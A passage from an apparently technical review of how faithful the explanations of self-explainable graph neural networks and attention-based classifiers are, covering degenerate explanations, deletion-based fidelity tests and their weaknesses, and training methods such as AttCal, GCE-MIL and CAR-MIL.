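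SMGNN's explanations on RBGV encode the class in a way the theorem doesn't cover. In the run described, SMGNN highlighted two nodes in negative graphs and none in positive ones. An empty explanation can also indicate a class, as long as the other class has a non-empty one.

On the same dataset, GSAT highlights a single red or blue node, which is a trivial explanation. A blue node by itself counts as a positive graph because blue nodes outnumber red ones. Highlighting it is less misleading than highlighting the violet node, because its colour matters to the task. But a reader could still conclude that one blue node determined the label, when the model must have compared all the red and blue nodes to be right every time.

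GSAT gave every word in the sentences a score close to 1. This explanation is sufficient because it leaves nothing out, but it is uninformative. For the molecules, Azzolin and colleagues point out that the highlighted atoms alone give little information about mutations, but they acknowledge that nobody can tell by eye whether the explanations are faithful.

Neither the type of model nor its accuracy predicts which outcome a user will get. SMGNN did badly on the digits and well on the sentences, with similar accuracy on both. How strongly the settings favor small explanations may matter more. In the four clearest failures (DIR and SMGNN on RBGV, SMGNN on the digits, and DIR on the sentences), the researchers had changed the settings to encourage smaller explanations. On the digits, they made SMGNN's size penalty a hundred times stronger than in their ordinary training. For DIR, they cut the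 share of nodes it could highlight from 50% to 1% on RBGV and from 60% to 10% on the sentences, which lowered accuracy by only about two points. These results show that degenerate explanations can arise without anyone planting them, but not how common they are under typical settings.

### Self-explaining models against random subgraphs

Earlier tests had cast doubt on self-explainable GNNs, including some with other designs. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared four models' explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. One model, GISST, selects edges and features under a size penalty. The others, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, classify a graph by its similarity to learned prototypes, which represent typical examples of a class, and then mark the part of the graph that matched.

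The study used two datasets of molecules and two artificial ones, but excluded ProtGNN from the artificial datasets because it classified them poorly. That left 14 combinations of model and dataset. The explanations were more sufficient than random subgraphs in 11 of them, as measured by Fidelity−, but more necessary in only 7, as measured by Fidelity+. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, so these counts are a rough guide.

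In the worst case, a perfectly accurate model gave explanations that were less faithful than random subgraphs by both measures. One version of PIGNN correctly classified every graph in BA-2Motifs, a dataset in which a house or a five-node ring determines the label. When the model received only its own explanation, its Fidelity− (lower is better) was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for random subgraphs. Removing the explanation almost never mattered, giving a Fidelity+ (higher is better) of 0.01, while removing a random subgraph gave 0.50. On a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain, the same model had a Fidelity− of 0.07 and clearly beat random subgraphs on both measures.

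These failures can also happen without a code. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype model may be faithful to its prototypes but lose that faithfulness when it translates them into nodes and edges. Such a model doesn't classify from the highlighted subgraph alone, so the basic argument for f(G) = g(e(G)) doesn't apply to it.

### Redundant and unstable explanations

Reducing the pressure for short explanations might discourage codes, but it causes a different problem. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that models trained from different random starting values gave inconsistent explanations. They attribute this to redundancy. When the penalty for highlighting an extra edge is small, the selector adds edges that the task doesn't require, and these edges differ between training runs. Combining the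 explanations of several models reduced the effects of redundancy, but the redundancy itself was hard to remove.

An explanation can also change when the same trained model runs again with only that explanation as input. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. The selector often highlighted different parts the second time, though one might expect it to highlight the same parts if the subgraph contains what the model relies on. Most of the changes affected parts that the benchmarks mark as unimportant, while the important parts stayed fairly stable.

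Tai and colleagues treat this self-consistency as a consequence of faithfulness, by which they mean sufficiency, but neither property guarantees the other. If a graph contains two houses, the selector might highlight both on the first pass and only one on the second without changing the prediction. A degenerate explanation can also be perfectly self-consistent. In RBGV, the green node on its own is a graph with no red or blue nodes. The counts are equal, so the example model highlights the green node again and the label stays negative.

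Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, attribute the changes to message passing. Suppose a node has two neighbours with values 4 and 10, which sum to 14 on the first pass. If the selector scores the two edges 0.9 and 0.2, the sum on the second pass is 0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6. This changes the node's vector, which in turn changes the edge scores that the selector computes from it.

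They hypothesize that important edges stay stable because their scores depend more on the nodes at their ends than on their surroundings. They tested this with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs by comparing each edge's change in score with the changes around it. Under a weak size penalty, these changes were correlated for unimportant edges but much less so for important ones. The correlation for important edges rose as the penalty grew. At the strongest setting, it exceeded the correlation for unimportant edges, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the evidence consists of correlations for one model on one artificial dataset.

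They then used the instability to correct explanations after training. If an edge's score m changes by Δ between the two passes, its new score is

max(0, (1 − ηΔ) × m)

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up with 0.4, below an edge that stays at 0.6 on both passes. Across four kinds of model and four datasets, this brought the explanations closer to the benchmarks' known answers in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points of AUC. The effect on faithfulness was less consistent. For graph attention networks trained on molecules that may cause mutations, agreement with the known answers rose from 91.7% to 93.1%, but Fidelity− worsened from 0.4% to 1.2%.

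## How far can the faithfulness tests be trusted?

Most faithfulness tests delete part of the input, so the classifier receives inputs unlike its training data, such as a review with 90% of the words missing. If the prediction changes, the classifier may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. In the ImageNet experiment of Hooker and colleagues, most of the drop in accuracy occurred because the inputs were unfamiliar.

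Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual form of this objection is too weak. They point out that for one trained model, the cause of a change in output is clear, because the experimenter replaced some words. A model trained on such altered inputs would be a different model. They argue instead that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on the random starting values and the designer's settings.

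In their example, someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by how much the predicted probability drops when BERT's mask token replaces the word. The training data never contained a lone mask, so it can't have taught the model what to output for one. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, even though both models learned the same thing about the word.

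The results also depend on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared the models' accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention to the words or replaced them with mask tokens. Cutting the words out of the text, as DeYoung and colleagues do, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more on film-review sentences, and setting their vectors to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points more. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model, which should give the most natural text, regularly left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, perhaps because the new words added evidence of their own.

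### Three replies and what they cost

Retraining on the altered inputs makes them familiar, but the test then evaluates a different model from the one in use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that retraining also takes a lot of computation and leaks the label. The label leaks because the explanation determines which parts are removed, so the pattern of gaps can reveal the class. If a heatmap marks a bird exactly, for example, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. A retrained network can recognise the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the accurate heatmap gets a poor score.

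Another response is to train the model on texts with random deletions from the start. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on texts with deletions by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the explanation scores considerably. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a method called Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME with ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0 points, where lower is better). With models trained on deletions, LIME had the better score (27.1 against 31.0).

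Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs heavily influenced the original scores. They are probably right, but the two sets of scores come from different models, so part of the change may reflect a real difference in which words the models rely on.

Madsen and colleagues train the model with anything from 0% to 100% of the words masked, leaving half of each batch unmasked. They then test statistically whether the masked texts are still unfamiliar to the model. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove there are none. Their approach tests the same model that makes the predictions, as long as its developer trained it this way. Anyone checking an existing classifier would have to fine-tune it first, and would then be testing the fine-tuned version.

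The mildest reply is to delete less. *Towards Robust Fidelity* removes only a random share of the explanation, or of everything outside it. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, object that a classifier may be unreliable even after small deletions, and that a fixed share of a large region is still many parts. They therefore fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs with up to a share β of their parts removed, and never remove more than that in the test. If an input has 100 parts and 80 are outside the explanation, removing half of those 80 would delete 40 parts, but with β = 0.1 the test removes at most 10.

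To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random error to existing explanation methods, so that they knew the correct ranking. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, text and time series. Ordinary fidelity sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answers. But the check assumes that the original method was reasonably faithful, and F-Fidelity again tests a fine-tuned copy of the classifier rather than the classifier itself.

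A mild deletion can also fail to reveal what a classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier checks whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and the graph has 41 blue and 30 red. Deleting a tenth of these nodes can't change which color is in the majority, so the test wouldn't show that the prediction depends on them.

### Tests that disagree with each other

Even if strange inputs were not a problem, different tests could rank the same explanations differently. In the toy review "film superb overlong", the probability of "positive" is 0.550 when only "film" is kept and 0.269 when only "overlong" is kept, so "film" is the better explanation by sufficiency. Deleting "film" raises the probability by 0.166, while deleting "overlong" raises it by 0.041, so "overlong" is better by comprehensiveness.

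Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity (the squared-error measure that Wang and colleagues call unfaithfulness) in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They attribute the disagreement to choices that the definition of faithfulness leaves open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. A researcher has to justify these choices by what the explanation is for.

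Shanklin and colleagues present a case study of US lenders, who must state the principal reasons when they refuse a loan. One bank proposed to choose the reasons by their average Shapley-type contribution. Shanklin and colleagues find that the rules for these notices support some of the choices behind that procedure but don't settle others. Research papers often don't discuss such choices. Lyu and colleagues observe that researchers usually use only one test, which makes results from different studies hard to compare.

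### Agreement with another method

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to five newer methods and to DistilBERT, a small transformer. For each of five datasets, they ranked the words of 500 texts by each method and calculated Kendall's τ between the rankings. They used attention rollout for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for the LSTM. The table gives the range of average τ across the datasets.

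| Methods compared | DistilBERT | LSTM, single texts | LSTM, pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and each of the five others | 0.05–0.27 | 0.11–0.25 | 0.01–0.32 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.21–0.33 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05–0.22 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.25–0.50 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.22–0.40 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39–0.55 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.65–0.81 |

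On single texts with the LSTM, the other methods agreed with each other but not with attention, which supports Jain and Wallace. On DistilBERT, almost no two methods agreed. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, produced nearly unrelated rankings. A low correlation between attention and one of these methods therefore can't show that attention is the inaccurate one.

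High agreement between methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agree best in every column because Grad-SHAP is built on integrated gradients, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. Some of those mistakes are predictable on graphs, where interactions between edges cause errors in the gradient. A score that matched the gradient perfectly would have the same errors. Wang and colleagues found that integrated gradients, which is well regarded for image models, was less faithful on GNNs.

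Kendall's τ can also exaggerate disagreement. In one film-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but the average τ was 0.01 because they ordered the remaining words differently. Neely and colleagues recommend against using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They suggest asking people whether explanations match their intuition for the task, but that would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

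### Scores without a reference point

The comparison with random subgraphs by Christiansen and colleagues also showed that even the best scores can be uninformative, because random subgraphs can match them. One measure was how far the class probabilities move when a model receives only its explanation, where 0 is perfect. ProtGNN scored 0.00 on a set of molecules, the best result in the study, but random subgraphs of the same size also scored 0.00. Evidently, ProtGNN's probabilities hardly moved whichever part of the molecule it received. On another dataset, the highest Fidelity+ was 0.56, and random subgraphs also scored 0.56.

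A random baseline also helps with the problem of strange inputs, since deleting random parts makes an input strange too. The control is imperfect because explanations often form one connected region, and removing a region may disturb a model more or less than removing scattered random parts. Beating the baseline is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because raw attention often does so while missing much of what a classifier uses.

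### Explanations known to be unfaithful

Before 2026, researchers validated faithfulness measures mostly by comparing their scores with human-defined answers or by adding random errors to explanations, as Zheng and colleagues did. Azzolin and colleagues instead tested whether the measures reject explanations known to be unfaithful. These explanations came from the self-explainable GNNs that they had trained to encode the label by highlighting irrelevant nodes.

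Each graph was tested with up to 50 of the changes that a measure allows. A sufficiency measure rejects an explanation if at least one change outside the explanation alters the predicted class or leaves the model very uncertain. A necessity measure rejects an explanation if at least one change to the explanation leaves the prediction the same. The rejection ratio is the share of explanations rejected, and here it should be close to 100%.

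They also ran the reverse check, training models on the red and blue graphs (RBGV) and the digits to highlight everything relevant, such as all the blue nodes in a positive graph. A sufficiency measure should reject almost none of these explanations. Each cell below gives the range over three models.

| Measure | Red and blue nodes | Sentences | Molecules | Digits | Sufficient explanations wrongly rejected |
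|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity−: delete everything else | 12–32% | 8–51% | 21–70% | 65–93% | 1–22% |
| Fidelity+: delete the explanation | 15–27% | 9–44% | 4–5% | 38–58% | not tested |
| Delete random edges outside it | 0–11% | 4–14% | 70–75% | 99% | 0–15% |
| Swap the rest with another graph's | 0–3% | 7–14% | 99% | 99% | 35–93% |
| EST | 48–49% | 49–62% | 94–97% | 100% | 1–7% |

The example model that uses the green node as a code for "negative" and the violet node for "positive" shows how an unfaithful explanation can pass. Take a negative graph with 41 red nodes and 30 blue ones, where the explanation is the green node:

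- Deleting edges never changes the prediction, because the model only counts nodes.
- Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red and no blue nodes. The model treats a tie as negative, so the prediction stays the same and the green node looks sufficient.
- Deleting the green node removes the signal that the classifier expects, so its output becomes uncertain and the green node looks necessary.
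- Swapping in the rest of another negative graph brings in at least as many red nodes as blue ones, so the prediction stays negative.

The green node therefore passes both the sufficiency and necessity tests. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity measures are unsuitable for finding such codes, because the classifier does depend on the code it receives.

On the red and blue graphs, the swap test rejected at most 3% of the unfaithful explanations but 76% to 93% of the sufficient ones, nearly the opposite of what it should do. Suppose a positive graph has 20 blue nodes and 10 red, and the explanation is all 20 blue nodes. The test replaces the 10 red nodes with the part of another positive graph that lies outside that graph's explanation, which might be 50 red nodes. The new graph, with 20 blue nodes and 50 red, really is negative, so the prediction changes and the test rejects a good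 explanation.

### The largest change over all intermediate graphs

Azzolin and colleagues attribute these failures to the narrow range of changes that each measure allows. Their own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), considers every graph G′ that contains the explanation R and lies within the full graph G:

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here f is the whole model, including its selector, and d measures the difference between two predictions. Taking the maximum prevents many deletions that barely change the prediction from hiding one that changes it a lot. There are too many graphs G′ to try them all, so in practice EST samples them. It always keeps the explanation, keeps each other node with probability one half, and then keeps each remaining edge with the same probability.

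On the red and blue graphs and on the sentences, EST rejected about half of the unfaithful explanations, while the other measures often rejected almost none. In a test with GSAT on the red and blue graphs, trying more changes raised EST's rejection ratio to about 65%, while other measures either didn't improve or levelled off around 17%.

The sampling probably explains many of the misses. In a positive graph with 30 red nodes and 41 blue ones, a random half of the nodes has at least as many red as blue about 12% of the time, so 50 samples will almost certainly include one that changes the prediction. With 10 red nodes and 60 blue ones, the chance per sample is less than one in a billion, although a researcher could easily change the prediction by deleting the blue nodes.

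If EST checked every graph it covers, it would reject at least as many explanations as Fidelity−, because one of those graphs is the explanation on its own. But EST samples only 50 graphs, and in one case on the sentences it rejected 49% of explanations while Fidelity− rejected 50%. Always including the explanation on its own as one of the 50 graphs would be an easy improvement.

EST also found problems in models that nobody had manipulated. When GSAT highlighted a single red or blue node, EST rejected 59% of its explanations, compared with 12% for Fidelity− and 6% for random edge deletion. EST was less successful with the digit models that used coloured corners but highlighted only the digit, rejecting 51% to 54% of their explanations, barely more than Fidelity− did.

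Strange inputs are a problem for EST too. One odd subgraph among the 50 is enough to make it reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they would rather reject a good explanation than accept a misleading one. False alarms were rare on the red and blue graphs and the digits. For the molecules, nobody knows what a sufficient explanation looks like, so some of the 94% to 97% rejected there may be partly due to the strangeness of half-deleted molecules.

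EST also can't detect irrelevant parts of an explanation. If the explanation is the entire graph, the only possible G′ is the graph itself, and EST is zero. GSAT highlighted whole sentences in the sentiment task, and EST rejected none of its explanations. An EST result therefore needs to be reported with the explanation's size.

### What a pass and a fail license

A failed sufficiency test shows that something outside the highlighted part can change the model's output. To conclude that the model also relies on it for ordinary inputs, a researcher has to rule out that the output changed only because deleting parts of the input made it unusual. They could replace the deleted parts with realistic alternatives, for example, or check that explanations known to be sufficient pass the same test.

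A failed necessity test shows only that the rest of the input can support the prediction on its own. The model may still have used both the highlighted part and the rest, as with the tissue slides that had two lesions. Passing the test shows that the output depends on the highlighted part, but that part may be a code for the prediction rather than evidence for it.

Passing a sufficiency test means that none of the changes tried changed the prediction. If 50 random changes leave it unchanged, up to about 6% of all such changes could still alter it, at the 95% confidence level. These rare changes may be the ones that matter, as in the graph with 60 blue nodes.

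On the red and blue graphs, a rejection by EST was much stronger evidence than a pass. EST rejected about 48% of the unfaithful explanations and about 1% of the sufficient ones. For an auditor who initially considers the two kinds equally likely, a rejection raises the probability that the explanation is unfaithful from 50% to 98%, while a pass lowers it only to 34%.

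## Can training make these explanations more faithful?

A developer whose classifier fails these tests can retrain it instead of looking for a better explanation method. Some training methods push attention towards the words that people would highlight, to make the explanations more plausible. Others reward explanations according to how the output changes when the input or the weights change, which is closer to training for faithfulness. Both kinds of training produce a new model, and its explanations may describe it well, but they don't add to what we know about the old one.

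### Training on human highlights

In attention supervision, people mark the words that justify each label, and training adds a term for how far the attention weights are from those marks:

loss = classification error + λ × distance between attention and human marks

Training attention to match human marks resembles the penalty that Pruthi and colleagues used to keep attention away from gender words, and a classifier can satisfy it in the same way. Suppose the classifier rates the film about Iran as negative because of the word "Iran", while people marked "disappointed". The encoder can copy information from "Iran" into the vector at "disappointed", and the attention layer can put its weight there. The heatmap would then match the human marks even though the classifier still relied on "Iran".

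Researchers therefore have to measure faithfulness separately. In *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback*, Liu (2026) measured it for four versions of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. The first used ordinary attention. Liu describes the second, SANA, as supervised by expert annotations, and groups the third, DAS, with methods that construct their training signals automatically. The fourth used Liu's own method, AttCal.

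To measure plausibility, three annotators chose the three most important words in each of 100 film-review sentences. An overlap of 0.5 means a model's top three words included two of theirs. The other columns are averages over news topics, film reviews and film-review sentences.

| Training | Overlap with people's choices | Fall in text similarity when the top 3 words are masked | Accuracy with only the top words | Accuracy on full texts |
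|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.43 | 13.3% | 61.9% | 89.5% |
| SANA | 0.52 | 19.2% | 65.7% | 84.3% |
| DAS | 0.57 | 20.4% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| AttCal | 0.68 | 25.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

SANA improved plausibility and both measures of faithfulness, but accuracy on full texts fell by about five points. Its explanations also matched human judgments less closely than those of DAS, so using expert annotations wasn't the best way to improve even plausibility. The faithfulness results lack a random baseline for each model. A model that handles masked text better would keep more of its accuracy whichever words it received, and this would be mistaken for more faithful attention weights.

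### Spreading or concentrating the weights

Attention on a tissue slide can collapse onto a few regions, and several methods counteract this by spreading the weights out. On a slide with two lesions, wider attention might show both. *CAR-MIL* compares one of these methods, ACMIL, with ordinary attention pooling on CAMELYON16. For locating tumour patches, ACMIL's attention had an area under the precision–recall curve of 95.4 out of 100, against 93.2 for ordinary attention, and its classification was slightly better too. The localisation score measures agreement with tumour outlines, so it doesn't show that the classifier relied on the highlighted patches.

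Other methods concentrate the weights, for example by replacing softmax with a function that produces exact zeros. A zero weight removes a word's vector from that weighted average, but the vectors at other positions may already contain information about the word. Sparse weights make a heatmap easier to read, but whether they make it more faithful depends on what the vectors contain.

### Rewarding attention to influential words

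AttCal trains attention on the effects of deleting words, much as Knyazev and colleagues did for graph nodes, but without calculating a separate score for every word:

1. It picks a few words at random, favouring those with large attention weights, and removes them.
2. A small feedback network, trained on the class labels, turns the original text x and the shortened text x′ into vectors F(x) and F(x′).
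3. AttCal computes a reward from the distance between the two vectors.
4. It adjusts the attention parameters so that deletions with high rewards become more likely, which raises the attention weights of the words they removed.

The reward is

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ − λ × max(0, increase in classification loss)

In the toy review "film superb overlong", deleting the words one at a time changes the probability of "positive" by 0.166, 0.208 and 0.041. Dividing by the total gives target weights of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. But using these weights changes how much each deletion affects the classifier's output. Recalculating the targets gives 0.21, 0.71 and 0.08, and further rounds move nearly all the weight to "superb". The heatmap is then accurate because the classifier now ignores the other two words. Its probability of "positive" has risen from 0.715 to about 0.95, although "overlong" is a criticism.

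The second part of the reward is puzzling because it penalises deletions that make the classification worse, which are the ones that remove the most necessary words. Suppose deleting one word moves the vector by 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.4, while deleting another moves it by 0.4 and leaves the loss unchanged. With λ = 1, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.4, so training favours the word that the classification needs less. Liu includes the penalty to keep training stable.

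AttCal's lead in the similarity column of the table is weak evidence, because that measure is close to the reward. Accuracy with only the top words is more independent of the reward, and AttCal beats ordinary attention by nine points on that measure. How many words the models kept is unclear, because the paper mentions both the top 5% and five tokens, and 5% of a 20-word sentence is one word.

A deletion test on news articles gave a mixed result. Removing the word AttCal ranked highest sharply reduced its accuracy, as expected if the ranking is faithful. But after five deletions, AttCal was still more accurate than the ordinary model, which suggests that the later words in its ranking were less necessary.

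AttCal raised the accuracy of seven language models with about six to nine billion parameters on all five datasets, by up to 15 percentage points. Liu compared these models with their original versions, so the larger gains may come partly from training on the task. In a comparison of RoBERTa variants, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on news topics and 0.7 on film-review sentences.

Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The abstract reports a gain of 15.8% for Llama3-8B, but the results show a rise from 75.2% to 84.0%. RoBERTa with AttCal has an accuracy of 92.1% on news topics in one experiment and 84.8% in another, and Liu doesn't explain the difference.

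### A gate that selects tissue patches

Li and Su designed GCE-MIL to fix the failures they had found in attention maps of tissue slides. It adds a gate π between 0 and 1 for each patch. In attention-pooling models, the gate multiplies the patch's attention weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If two patches each have an attention weight of 0.5 and their gates are 0.9 and 0.1, their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

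Training adds two terms to the usual loss. A budget term penalises the model when the average gate exceeds 0.05, so only about 5% of the tissue can count fully. A grounding term favours patches that match eight written descriptions, such as "necrotic tumor cells". An existing model trained on pathology images and text measures the match r of each patch with each description, and the patches' combined coverage of a description is

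coverage = 1 − Π (1 − π × r)

If each fully selected patch has a match of 0.5, one patch gives a coverage of 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875, so each additional patch adds less. After training, the method selects all patches with gates above 0.5, then adds more patches until coverage reaches 0.95.

Over the nine datasets, keeping only the selected patches raised performance by 0.004, and removing them lowered it by 0.176. Ordinary attention had lost 0.078 in the first test and only 0.033 in the second. Li and Su also compared selections of equal size on the breast tissue dataset BRACS, where every method selected about 5% of the patches:

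| Patches selected | Macro-F1 with these patches | Loss when they are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.431 | 0.048 |
| Highest attention | 0.597 | 0.151 |
| Highest gradient | 0.613 | 0.166 |
| Highest occlusion effect | 0.628 | 0.196 |
| GCE-MIL | 0.748 | 0.412 |

These are large improvements in both sufficiency and necessity. The gate is also harder to misuse than the selector in a self-explainable GNN. A small network computes each patch's gate from that patch's own vector and position, so it can't classify the whole slide and then select an irrelevant patch as a code for the answer.

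The training loss has no term for the effect of removing the selected patches, even though Li and Su say they optimise necessity directly. Their results suggest that the budget did more to make the evidence necessary than the grounding term, to which they attribute this effect. On BRACS, adding the budget raised the loss after removal from 0.090 to 0.318, while adding the grounding term later raised it only from 0.377 to 0.403. The descriptions of diseased tissue probably help plausibility more than necessity.

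Training a model with a tight limit on how many patches it uses can make the selected patches necessary, because the model learns to ignore the alternatives. If a slide has two lesions and the model learns to use only one, removing that lesion will change the prediction. The map is then faithful, but the classifier can no longer fall back on the other lesion.

The comparison also favours GCE-MIL because its model trains with most patches nearly switched off. A slide reduced to 5% of its patches therefore resembles its training data, whereas an ordinary model was never trained on such slides. Li and Su could separate this advantage from any improvement in patch selection by ranking patches by attention inside the retrained model.

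Predictive performance improved slightly. Of the 81 combinations of model and dataset, 36 were for classification, where macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.024, and 45 were for survival, where the C-index rose by an average of 0.014. The classification gain averaged 0.046 on BRACS but only about 0.01 on the prostate and lung datasets. Li and Su had used BRACS to choose the strength of the two extra terms, which may explain some of the difference.

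### Factual and counterfactual attention

*CAR-MIL* trains two attention modules on the same patches with a shared classifier. The "factual" module makes the prediction. The "counterfactual" module learns attention scores that stay close to the factual ones but lead to a different prediction:

loss = classification error + α × (penalty for similar predictions) + λ × (distance between the attention scores)

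Exchanging the weights of "superb" and "overlong" in the toy review gives 0.6 for "film", 0.1 for "superb" and 0.3 for "overlong", and lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.715 to 0.530. Subtracting these weights from the original ones gives 0 for "film", 0.2 for "superb" and −0.2 for "overlong". Unlike ordinary attention weights, these differences can be negative, and they correctly attribute none of the change to "film".

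The method did well on collections of handwritten digits where the task's rule determines which digits support or oppose the label. In one task, it scored 89.7 for identifying both kinds of digit, compared with 53.1 for ordinary attention. Both models scored 86.8 for supporting digits alone, so the whole gain comes from having a second map for opposing evidence. Passing one digit at a time through the ordinary model and recording its prediction did nearly as well as the new method, scoring 87.7 without any retraining. These scores measure agreement with the task's rule, not with what the model used.

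The paper tests faithfulness on breast cancer slides by removing patches in order of importance. Confidence fell steadily for CAR-MIL but not for ordinary attention pooling. However, CAR-MIL's patches were ranked by the difference between its two maps, and the other model's by plain attention. Signed scores like that difference usually beat plain attention even without retraining, so the test can't show how much the training contributed. The test is also close to CAR-MIL's training objective, which rewards a link between that difference and the prediction.

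The counterfactual map can differ greatly from the factual map, although the method's description suggests a small edit. With one of the two distance measures, the two maps on BRACS had a correlation of −0.67, so patches with high scores in one tended to have low scores in the other. The counterfactual map therefore can't be assumed to show the smallest change that would alter the prediction.

CAR-MIL at least maintained accuracy. The AUC for predicting TP53 mutations rose from 74.0 to 78.1, and balanced accuracy on BRACS rose from 38.2% to 43.1%, though scores varied by several points between runs. In statistical tests, no other attention-based method was significantly better than CAR-MIL on any dataset, which is weaker evidence than showing that CAR-MIL was significantly better than the others.

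### Asking a graph classifier to repeat its explanation

Self-explainable GNNs often highlight different edges when they receive their own explanation as input. Tai and colleagues turned this inconsistency into a training signal. They first train the model normally, then freeze the part that computes the node vectors and fine-tune the rest with an extra loss:

self-consistency loss = |first explanation − second explanation|

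A model can reduce this loss to zero by giving every edge a score of 1. The two inputs are then identical, and so are their explanations. Tai and colleagues later reported that this happened to a graph attention network (GAT) trained on molecules that may cause mutations. SMGNN in the table is the same design with a penalty on the size of the explanation.

| Model | Agreement with known answers (AUC) | Fidelity− (lower is better) | Average edge score | Accuracy |
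|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 91.7% | 0.37% | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| GAT, self-consistency | 81.8% | 0.00% | 99.99% | 93.7% |
| SMGNN | 98.1% | 1.72% | 20.5% | 89.5% |
| SMGNN, self-consistency | 98.3% | 0.61% | 9.6% | 91.2% |
| GSAT | 99.0% | 1.11% | 44.4% | 92.4% |
| GSAT, self-consistency | 99.4% | 0.17% | 47.1% | 93.5% |

The GAT got a perfect Fidelity− score by highlighting the whole molecule. Self-consistency training with the size penalty made the explanations shorter and more sufficient, and it raised accuracy. Without a size penalty, the training improved agreement with the known answers in 13 of 16 cases across four models and four datasets, although many of the gains were small.

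Tai and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity measures favour this training. If the model produces the same explanation from the full graph and from the explanation alone, its classifier receives nearly the same input both times, so its prediction should hardly change. The training also can't rule out codes, since a degenerate explanation can be perfectly self-consistent. Azzolin and colleagues' EST measure would be a more independent check, because it also tests graphs that lie between the explanation and the full input.

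*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) takes a closely related approach, repeatedly applying a model to its own explanations and then fine-tuning it to make them more stable. This improved classification on graphs with strong misleading correlations, and the fine-tuning brought the explanations closer to the known answers. These results suggest that repeated explanation is useful, but agreement with known answers does not measure faithfulness.

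### Adding a readable rule

For some tasks, no training can produce a subgraph that is both short and faithful. If the task is to detect whether a graph has at least one edge, for example, only the full set of edges is necessary, because removing fewer would not change the answer. Azzolin and colleagues therefore let the model explain part of its decision with a rule instead of a subgraph.

A dual-channel GNN combines an ordinary self-explainable GNN with a simple linear model that adds up the features of all the nodes. A small network learns how much to use each channel. To decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, the linear model can give each blue node a weight of 1 and each red node −1. With 41 blue and 30 red nodes, the total is 11 and the label is positive. These weights show that the model compares the two counts, which highlighting individual nodes cannot show.

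Azzolin and colleagues switched off one channel at a time in the trained models. The table gives accuracy for the version based on GSAT.

| Task | Full model | Without the subgraph channel | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blue or red nodes? | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| At least two red nodes and a cycle? | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Which motif is present? | 93% | 34% | 93% |

This is strong evidence that the models used the channels they appeared to use. The researchers changed the working model rather than a retrained copy, and the training objective did not include the test. The models combined the two channels only for the task that needed both. The linear weights also matched the correct rule for the red and blue nodes.

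On five real datasets, accuracy stayed within about two points of the single-channel models. The rule was most useful for the AIDS molecule dataset and for sentences labelled by sentiment. On AIDS, Azzolin and colleagues found that a simple rule about the number of nodes was enough for a perfect score, matching an earlier finding by other researchers. On digit images and molecules labelled by mutagenicity, the models used only the subgraph channel, so the same risk of coded explanations remains.

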